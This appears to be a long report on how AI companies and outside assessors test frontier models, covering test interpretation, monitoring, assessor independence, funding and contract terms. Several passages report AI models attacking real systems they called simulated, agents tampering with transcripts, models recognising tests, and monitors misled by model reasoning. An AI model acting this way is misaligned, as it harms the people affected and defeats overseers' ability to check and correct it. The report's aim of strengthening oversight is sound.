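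Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section ordering it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Northgate therefore can't find out how Heron will behave by asking it, although a questionnaire takes far fewer resources than a simulation.

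The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models, but they think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such a remark in a transcript is weak evidence that the model didn't notice.

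Testers disagree about how to treat bad behaviour from a model that has recognised a simulation. Anthropic recreated its own incident and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to still count such behaviour as important evidence, because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use.

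AISI's advice seems better for a release decision. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems as simulated and attacked them. If Heron misbehaves in a test because it treats everything as simulated, it could make the same mistake in a customer's office. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when Heron has recognised the test, because the recognition may have caused it.

Realistic tests can still miss a danger if nobody thinks to test the situation in which it appears. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal behaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within the rules and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has since added one.

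### Writing the finding

In its first report on its incidents, in July, Anthropic attributed them mainly to operational failure, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. A finding should therefore separate what the model did, what it wrote about its reasons, and how the testers interpret both.

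Northgate's finding might read:

> With safeguards off, Heron 2.3 completed 9 of 50 practice break-ins (95% confidence interval: 9% to 31%), which is above our threshold of 5. With safeguards on, four testers made 300 attempts over three weeks to get help with a break-in, and none succeeded. For independent attempts of this kind, the success rate is probably below 1%, which does not meet our criterion of 0.1%. All attempts were in English, and we did not test requests that a user spreads over several chats. In 11 runs, Heron wrote that it might be in a test.

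The Frontier Model Forum lists mistakes that reviewers should look for in such reports: treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is none, picking only favorable results, relying on unchecked assumptions, and overestimating how hard it would be for an attacker to get past a safeguard. An executive who wanted to launch could make the first mistake by shortening the second paragraph to "300 attacks, no successes".

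AISI reports that Canada's AI safety institute advises evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but not to publish hazardous test questions or the details of successful attacks.

### Fixing, retesting and deciding

Suppose Northgate's testers continue to 3,000 attempts, including some that spread a request over several chats, and four of those succeed. Heron has failed the criterion, so the engineers add a monitor that checks all of a user's recent chats together.

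The testers first repeat the four successful attacks. The engineers knew about those attacks and may have blocked little else, so a tester who hasn't seen the fix should also invent new ones. The team kept its final tasks separate from its tuning tasks for the same reason. The testers should also send Heron ordinary questions from network administrators, because a monitor that blocks these questions will annoy customers, and somebody will eventually switch it off.

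The fix determines how much of the earlier testing still counts. If the engineers only added a monitor, the 2,996 attempts that failed before would almost certainly fail again. If they retrained Heron, those results apply to a model that Northgate no longer plans to sell, so the team has to repeat the capability tests and at least a sample of the attempts.

The head of assessment then signs the report or holds the release, as the charter provides. Northgate can also release Heron to fewer people. According to Kumari, Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit security flaws.

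### Monitoring after release

After release, Northgate will see attacks that its testers didn't think of. It needs to watch for them and to retest Heron after the changes the charter lists, when a new attack appears on public forums, or when customers start using Heron for something unexpected.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect bad intentions early, but that reasoning can also mislead it. Anthropic tested several monitors on its July incidents. One that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor, like the model, accepted the argument that nothing was real. The company's new live monitors, which can block actions before they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Northgate should show its monitor Heron's actions as well as Heron's explanations.

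People also need time to deal with the alerts. If Heron handles 10 million chats a month and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, staff will have 1,000 innocent chats to read each month. Tired reviewers may start dismissing alerts without looking closely. At Anthropic, reviewers of model training environments wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing an alert.

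Northgate should keep its complete logs from testing and use, because it may later learn of a problem nobody knew to look for. Anthropic, for example, found its January incident in August by searching old transcripts.

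## The outside assessors, their funding and their independence

Northgate's customers have only its word that its staff tested Heron properly. An outside assessor could give them a better reason to believe it, but there are few. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. They specialise in different things, and many depend in some way on the companies they examine.

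### Who can test a model

These are the best-known bodies in the United States and Britain that test models or supply the means to do so:

| Body | Kind | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Measure how much AI agents can do alone, review companies' risk reports, investigate incidents |
| SecureBio | Non-profit | Test whether a model's knowledge of biology is dangerous |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Test how models behave, for example in conversations about mental health |
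| Redwood Research | Non-profit | Study how people could lose control of AI, and help with investigations |
| Palisade Research | Non-profit | Study what models can do |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Test whether models scheme against the people in charge of them |
| Goodfire | Firm | Examine a model's inner workings |
| Irregular | Firm | Build practice networks for hacking tests |
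| Gray Swan | Firm | Run contests in which outsiders try to break a model's safeguards |
| Haize Labs | Firm | Generate attacks automatically |
| Scale AI | Firm | Write test questions and supply human testers |
| Faculty | Firm | Carry out red teaming for developers and government |
| Booz Allen | Government contractor | Test AI systems for the organisations that use them |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | British government | Attack safeguards and test for help with weapons and hacking |
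| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | Test models before release, by agreement with developers |

Northgate can hire the firms, but not METR, which takes no fees, or the government institutes, which choose what they test. To investigate corporate break-ins, it might buy practice networks from Irregular and ask AISI to attack Heron's safeguards. An office considering buying Heron has different questions and might go to Booz Allen, a contractor. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many tests measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes code with security flaws.

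A body can also be good at designing a test without being the right one to run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four ways to develop a test. A government can build it alone or with contractors, outsiders can build it with a grant, or the AI company can build it itself. The paper proposes nine criteria and applies them in two steps, first to identify who is capable of the work and then who is suitable. For a hacking test, Northgate's own security tester would pass the first step but fail the second if the public is meant to rely on the result.

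Most of these bodies focus on severe risks. Northgate also needs to know whether Heron treats job applicants fairly, but it can learn less about that from other developers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 company reports and 248 outside sources, and found that companies' own reporting on such questions is sparse and often superficial.

### Who sets standards or coordinates

Three well-known organisations would be the wrong ones to call for a test.

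The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a think tank that works on how outsiders should audit AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says AVERI will run some pilot audits but doesn't want to become a regular auditor. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, towards a goal of $13 million for 14 staff over two years. The goal works out to about $464,000 per person per year, a little more than the invented cost of a Northgate tester.

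The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations including AVERI and METR, publishes AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments. In September 2026 it issued an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which more than 100 people signed. The letter says that companies should not own or govern the organisations that assess them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.

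The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance for its member companies on how to test and when outsiders can help.

The people who write the rules are often the people who will have to follow them. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, and the chair of the AI Evaluator Forum works at Transluce. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The board member is also one of Brundage's co-authors, listed as an employee of the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that has donated to AVERI. Some of this overlap is unavoidable in a field of a few dozen organisations, and nobody else knows enough to write a useful standard. But people writing a standard are unlikely to include a rule that would disqualify their own organisations.

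### How much of the published testing outsiders do

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives the best count. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, and then to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or just over two per system card.

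The same few outside bodies appear repeatedly in system cards, and some have received money from developers they help assess. A small group of donors, companies and governments provides most of the visible funding. Researchers found this funding significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

Assessors can be expected to share donors more often than chance would predict, because anyone who cares enough about AI risk to fund one assessor will probably fund several. The overlap doesn't show that donors influence results, but it does mean that several assessors could lose money in the same year if one large donor lost interest.

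The researchers could count only what companies and funders had disclosed. Developers write the system cards and may leave out unwelcome outside tests as well as some internal tests. The missing internal tests probably outnumber the missing outside ones, which would put the true internal share above 68%. The count also gives a test that took an afternoon the same weight as one that took three months.

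### How dependence can bend a finding

Few assessors would take a bribe. A more likely problem is that an unwelcome finding costs the assessor something, so that close calls tend to go the company's way. Suppose $V$ is what a relationship with a company is worth to the assessor each year. If $p_1$ is the chance that it continues after a favourable report, and $p_2$ the chance after an unfavourable one, the expected yearly cost of giving bad news is

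$$(p_1 - p_2) \times V$$

If Northgate pays a small firm $500,000 a year, and a bad report cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, the report costs the firm $150,000 a year on average, and the firm's managers know this even if nobody at Northgate threatens them.

#### Payment

Apollo Research charges the companies it assesses, generally at a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from a company it assesses or expects to assess. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its assessment. These rules are sensible and stop a client from buying a good result on the current job, but they can't remove the incentive to please a client who might hire Apollo again. That incentive may grow, because Apollo announced in January 2026 that it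 would become a public benefit corporation, which may make a profit but also has a stated public purpose.

#### Access and free computing

An assessor that refuses money still needs models to test, and only the developer can provide access to unreleased ones. For a research organisation, this access may be the largest part of $V$ because it has no substitute. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has no remedy for this dependence. An assessor can disclose every grant and still know that it may lose access if it writes a harsh report.

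Developers also give assessors free use of their models, which they normally sell by the token (a piece of a word). Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment. They are less tempting than cash because METR can't pay salaries or rent with them. But if a developer withdrew them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or run fewer experiments, so they belong in $V$ too.

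#### Offices, friends and families

METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some employees of AI companies, and that some people who worked on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated people at the client would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

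Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. That's a good reason to tolerate former colleagues on an assessment team, but a weaker reason to tolerate close friends. Northgate could ask an assessor to assign somebody else or, if nobody else is qualified, to have a second person check the conclusions.

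#### The next job

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the assessment simultaneously works for the company or a direct competitor. As Bak-Coleman notes, an assessor who left the company last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. A member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR disclosed this, but its checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher worked on a report covering OpenAI after leaving the company, and the report's checklist omitted his recent job there.

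Scientific journals have stricter rules. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. The incentive is stronger for a person than for an organisation, because a developer's salary and shares can be worth several times a non-profit salary. Brundage and colleagues' cooling-off periods would help, but they only apply to people who change jobs, so a team also needs a rule for people who are still discussing a job with a developer.

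#### Rivals as owners

An assessor can also have reason to be too harsh if a competitor of the company it assesses owns a stake in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would assess its models from inside the company. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require disclosure of a competitor's stake but would not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the assessor. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so Northgate should consider Scale's ownership before giving it an unreleased model that competes with Meta's.

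American heart specialists have a workable compromise for their clinical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

#### Choosing what the public sees

A developer can get a misleading result from honest assessors by hiring several and quoting only the most favorable. Suppose Northgate's model Heron has a danger that each competent assessor has a 20% chance of missing. If Northgate hires five who work independently, the chance that at least one misses it is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$, and Northgate can then quote only that assessor in the system card. Contracts should therefore require the company to list every assessor it hired.

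Developers may also want alarming results. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers have used somewhat frightening findings about capability to their own advantage, by deciding who gets access and what to feature in system cards. A finding that Heron is nearly as capable as professional hackers would worry officials, but it would also show investors that Heron is powerful. A reader therefore has to ask which result the company wanted, as well as whether the assessor is friendly to the company.

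### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

METR has gone further than most to avoid these ties. It refuses money from the companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, whereas AVERI accepts donations from non-executive employees. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. Still, METR acknowledged in a report quoted by NPR that receiving access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

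That incentive became important in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI invited METR to investigate how its models came to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice. OpenAI also gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

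OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. METR had recently published a proposal for investigating such incidents, and it covered all three. The quality of OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope.

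The team could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed the model to its own researchers as well. The team had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

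OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages in response. They attached a statement that, apart from the redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. Outside assessors very rarely admit this. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions.

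This is a first-hand account of the access problem. The investigators' motive was partly public-spirited, because they wanted others to get access too, and that probably makes it harder to resist than a fee. The problem most likely affects what a report emphasises. Even if every number is right, a milder summary can change what a busy executive or journalist takes from the report.

#### The critics and the replies

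Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) calls the investigation incomplete because the visits were short and it relied on AI. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. She also reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing assessors too close to the companies.

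METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The second point answers the charge that he was on the board at the time, but a strict disclosure rule would also require saying when discussions about the seat began. People in the industry told Curi that AI research has always been a small community and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to testing models.

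Gyges goes further and says METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic under any similar arrangement, because it is too small, has too many personal ties, and has no powers that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection seems the strongest, because METR would need Anthropic's permission to come back, while a bank supervisor doesn't need the bank's.

But METR's record doesn't support the claim that its approval is automatic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which gives it free tokens, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. The Hugging Face report, also unflattering, describes about 700 agents joining the attack and evidence that agents had tampered with roughly 7% of the transcripts. It seems that METR will publish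 bad news, but that the developer has a large say in which questions METR gets to answer.

### Who should pay

Each source of money changes who picks the assessor and what bad news costs.

| Who pays | Who usually picks the assessor | What bad news could cost the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | The next contract, and access |
| Donors | The company and the assessor, by agreement | Access, and perhaps a donor's goodwill |
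| All developers, through a levy | The fund | Access, unless the fund can guarantee it |
| An insurer | The insurer | Little, if the insurer wants accurate prices |
| The state | Officials | Little if the law guarantees access, and access if it doesn't |

#### The company

The standard example of the risk in having companies pay their own assessors is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, which more than doubled the income Andersen could lose by upsetting Enron. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

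The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business would have prohibited Andersen's consulting. It would also seem to disqualify Accenture, which assesses Anthropic from inside the company while promoting Anthropic's products to businesses.

The rule would not have stopped the credit rating agencies from failing before the 2008 financial crisis, because their conflict of interest came from selling the ratings themselves, even without any consulting. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more lenient agency. An honest agency would have lost customers at once, while the penalty for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl expects competing AI auditors to behave the same way, even if the government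 licenses them.

Auditors have some reason to protect their reputation. Clients abandoned Andersen, Enron's auditor, after the Enron scandal. But Scholl notes that regulators have become reluctant to destroy a big accounting firm, because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000.

Illinois nevertheless uses this arrangement for its yearly audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the state's law, which requires each large developer to "retain a third party", so the developer picks its own auditor.

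#### Donors

Assessors funded by philanthropy don't rely on paid contracts with AI companies, but their donors may own shares in those companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the main funders of AI safety work through Coefficient Giving and a related foundation, and he has invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes an essay in which Kevin Bass claims that Anthropic shares indirectly support METR. Protos did not check the claim. It cites a Forbes estimate that Moskovitz and his wife gave a non-profit vehicle up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth more than $7 billion in May 2026. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in their foundation and bring them no personal benefit.

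Coefficient's known links to METR are less direct. Under its earlier name, Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Gyges says METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND that Coefficient had paid for. He concedes that he can't prove anyone meant Coefficient's money for METR. Coefficient isn't on METR's published list of supporters, but the list is incomplete. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

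It's hard to say which way such money would bias an assessor. Critics of METR's links with Anthropic expect METR to be too kind to the company. Other critics say donors from effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into preventing AI disasters, favour people who exaggerate the danger. Both biases could exist, and they wouldn't necessarily cancel out in any one report. Assessors could at least publish their large donors' holdings in AI companies, which Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 doesn't require.

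Money from donors lets an assessor turn down a bad contract. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, so it doesn't need anyone's fees. Few other assessors are in that position, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field.

#### A pooled levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each developer pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The biggest companies, which spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. If Northgate spent $1 billion, it would owe $500,000, slightly less than the staff cost of one major internal assessment.

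Under the proposal, an assessor could criticise Northgate without losing a customer. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would rotate after working with one company for a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference. Rotation would be difficult if only two or three organisations can do a particular biology test.

The weak point is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, provide the initial funding and bring the founding members together. The companies would also still decide what access to give, unless membership required them to accept the fund's terms.

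#### Insurers

An insurer has to pay if it misjudges a risk, so it has a good reason to assess risks accurately. There is a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed a person. The association grew into the TÜV organisations that now inspect cars and medical devices.

Brundage told Kahn that insurers could require audits before covering AI companies, or businesses that rely on AI. But an insurer pays for losses only up to the limit of its policy. If Northgate has $100 million of cover and Heron contributes to $1 billion of damage, the insurer pays a tenth of it. The insurer therefore has much less reason to investigate a rare catastrophe than a frequent small failure. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that AI risks, unlike car accidents, could hit many customers at once,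 and that insurers need clear liability laws before they can set prices.

#### The state

Government testers don't need a developer's money, but AISI and CAISI still need its cooperation to test an unreleased model, so they too could lose access after a harsh report. The European Commission is less exposed to this risk because it can carry out its own evaluations under the AI Act.

Governments also have their own interests. They buy AI and want their national companies to succeed, and a new administration can change what its testers look for. Brundage and colleagues propose a middle course in which private auditors conduct the audits and a non-profit body with government-approved standards can withdraw their accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors.

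According to Curi, Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They have the skill and computing power to do so, as well as strong reasons to find fault with a competitor and learn how its model works.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that offers much better evidence than these historical comparisons. The state required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

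The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. For these factories:

- The researchers assigned auditors at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technicians returned to a random sample of sites, without warning the auditors, and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

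The other factories kept the old system, and the researchers checked a sample of their auditors' readings too. The auditors reported that 7% of these factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put a number made up to please a client.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The more honest audits also led factories to cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

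We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. An AI fund that assigned and paid assessors but never checked their work would copy only part of the treatment. In the earlier formula, assignment and central payment brought $(p_1 - p_2)$ close to zero, while the checks and bonuses added a reward for being right.

AI models also differ from factories in important ways. A technician can measure a factory's emissions with a probe in the chimney, but nobody can look up the true chance that Heron will help a criminal. Gujarat could assign auditors at random because it had many with similar skills. SecureBio and Haize Labs have different skills, so choosing between them at random for a biology test would make little sense. The factories also had to admit their auditors by law, while most AI developers can still decide whom to let in, so changing how assessors are paid would not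 solve the access problem.

The method should carry over best to routine work with a checkable answer, such as whether Northgate ran the tests it promised, or how many of 50 practice break-ins Heron completed. A second team can repeat a random sample of that work. For less certain judgements, someone could secretly give assessors a model with known flaws and see who reports them. California's expert panel has suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself. If it does, it could phase in the change at random to find out whether assigned assessors report more problems than assessors chosen by companies.

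## Agreeing the terms of an outside assessment

Northgate has decided to bring in an outside assessor before it sells Heron. The terms the two sides agree will largely determine what the assessor can find. Honest, skilled testers who get four days with a filtered model can miss a danger they would have found in a month, and readers of their report may never learn why. The two sides should settle nine things in writing: the question, access, time, computing, payment, confidentiality, the right to publish, redactions and retesting.

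### The question

"Is Heron safe?" is too broad for anyone to answer. Northgate would ask a different question for each of the three functions in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025):

- To confirm a result: "Do Northgate's records support its claim that Heron completes 9 of 50 practice break-ins?"
- To test robustness: "Can your own attackers, using methods they choose, get Heron to help with a break-in?"
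- To supply missing expertise: "Which of these 200 answers about viruses would really help somebody make a weapon?"

Confirming a result can itself mean three different jobs, so the contract should name the one Northgate is buying.

| Job | What the assessor needs | What the assessor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication: run the company's tests again | A nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring guides | A test that measures the wrong thing |
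| Methodology review: check the design of the tests | Test designs, scoring guides and statistical methods | Errors that appear only when somebody runs the tests |
| Holistic review: check the reasoning from results to release | The company's safety claims, evidence, assumptions and thresholds | False or incomplete evidence that looks sound on paper |

Replication is the most direct check, but it isn't always practical. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a criminal could retrain the model to be dangerous in biology or hacking. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major AI companies could run such a large retraining experiment. OpenAI therefore ran it and asked outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks. It changed parts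 of the experiment in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. Northgate could promise in its contract to respond to recommendations in the same way, because otherwise a company can commission a review and ignore it.

The contract should also list what the assessor won't examine. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators, before they start, to define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they are leaving out. If the contract limits the assessment to English requests through the ordinary chat service, Northgate can't later present the result as evidence about stolen weights.

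### How much assurance to buy

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits. A higher level means the auditor has seen more and taken less on trust, not that the company is safer. An auditor could reach AAL-2 and still conclude that Northgate's precautions are terrible.

| Level | Rough price | Access and methods | What the auditor can detect | What can still go wrong | Readiness |
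|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Dangerous abilities or weak safeguards in that system | The company may have shown only its best results | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the company | Negligence, selective reporting, and differences between policy and practice | A determined company could still deceive the auditor | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
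| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | The full range of the company's systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | Problems that the company itself may not know about | Sophisticated deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Continuous auditing over years with access to all internal information | Deception serious enough to change the conclusions | Honest errors of judgement | Not yet feasible |

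*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of the proposal, describes AAL-4's access and what an AAL-2 audit would reveal.

The prices suggest roughly how long audits at the two lower levels might take. An assessment week at Northgate costs about $16,700 per person, based on the invented salary in the staffing budget. At that rate, the fee for an AAL-1 audit would pay for 18 to 36 person-weeks, or four people for one to two months. A $1 million fee for an AAL-2 audit would pay for 60 person-weeks, or about 15 weeks for the same four people. Northgate couldn't fit 15 weeks between finishing Heron and selling it, so an AAL-2 audit would have to run alongside development.

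Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. Northgate should probably start there and, before paying for AAL-2, check whether the firm it hires has people who can read governance records and interview staff. The levels don't suit every job. A contract to mark 200 answers about viruses, for example, has no assurance level, and a company that claimed one for it would be misleading its customers.

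### AEF-1 as a first draft

Northgate and its assessor don't need to write the contract from nothing, because they can start with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. SecureBio, which helped develop it, explains how it meets each of the main conditions:

1. *Sufficient access and resources.* SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and asks for another without filters or refusal training. It lists the versions it had, and says so in its report if the access was inadequate.
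2. *Few conflicts of interest.* No payment depends on the results, and no developer has organisational or financial control over the assessment. SecureBio discloses whether the company paid.
3. *Analytic autonomy.* The assessor chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text. The developer sees the report before publication so that it can point out confidential business information.
4. *Transparent methods and results.* A reader learns which tests the assessor ran, with which tools and settings, how long it had, and how any shortage of time or access probably affected its judgement.
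5. *Protection of sensitive information.* SecureBio withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property. A developer may not remove a result because it is unfavourable, and the report says whether the redactions materially affect the conclusions.

SecureBio adds its own rules so that a developer can't train a model to pass particular questions. It keeps some tasks entirely private, doesn't give companies the answers to its private tests, and reports only overall scores. Northgate should accept rules like these even though its engineers will want to see each failure.

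AEF-1 is vague about what counts as "sufficient" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify when an assessor needs each kind. An assessor can also accept poor terms and still comply with the standard, as long as it discloses them. The standard therefore helps readers judge a report, but it gives the assessor little power to demand better terms, and both sides still have to negotiate the details.

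### Access

Charnock and colleagues offer a vocabulary for this clause. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, then combine the first two into three access levels. In their own reading, these levels correspond to the European Union's Code of Practice, which tells companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but leaves the word vague.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
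|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, which can include versions without filters or refusals, and the model's written reasoning | Gray-box: also word probabilities, some internal signals, and retraining on the assessor's data | White-box: all internal signals, any kind of retraining, and direct tests of the filters |
| Information | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and topics left out of the training data | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and red-team transcripts |
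| Matching term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| When it might suit | A minor update, or a low-risk model | A big jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the result |
| A test it makes possible | Ask a version without refusals to do the dangerous task | Measure the chance of a rare answer directly | Look for internal signs that the model is lying |

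SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows the value of the first test. SecureBio asked OpenAI's model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening tools used by companies that make DNA to order. The version OpenAI planned to release refused. A version without refusal training found a known method that got past one commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

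Turning off the filters isn't enough for such a test. When SecureBio tested the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI had disabled the filters around the model, but the model still refused many tasks, and SecureBio said this limited its analysis. Northgate's contract should therefore require a version without refusal training, not just one "without safeguards".

For the second test, suppose Heron starts its reply to a certain dangerous request with "Sure, here's how" once in 5,000 attempts. An assessor who can only read replies needs about 15,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this. An assessor who can see the probability of each word can calculate the chance of that opening almost at once. The calculation covers only that wording, so the assessor still has to think of other ways Heron might agree.

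The third test requires white-box access. If Heron responds that it doesn't know how to break into a network, the assessor can check whether its internal signals resemble those that appear when it gives a false answer. This may reveal an ability that questioning would not. White-box access also gives the assessor enough information to reconstruct parts of the model, so Northgate would reasonably want the work done on its own servers.

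Companies can also help an assessor while sharing very little information. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once simply told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. If a company instead reports a contradiction, the assessor knows that it should look again.

### Time

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that assessors with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. Companies often allow much less time. For example, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had one week.

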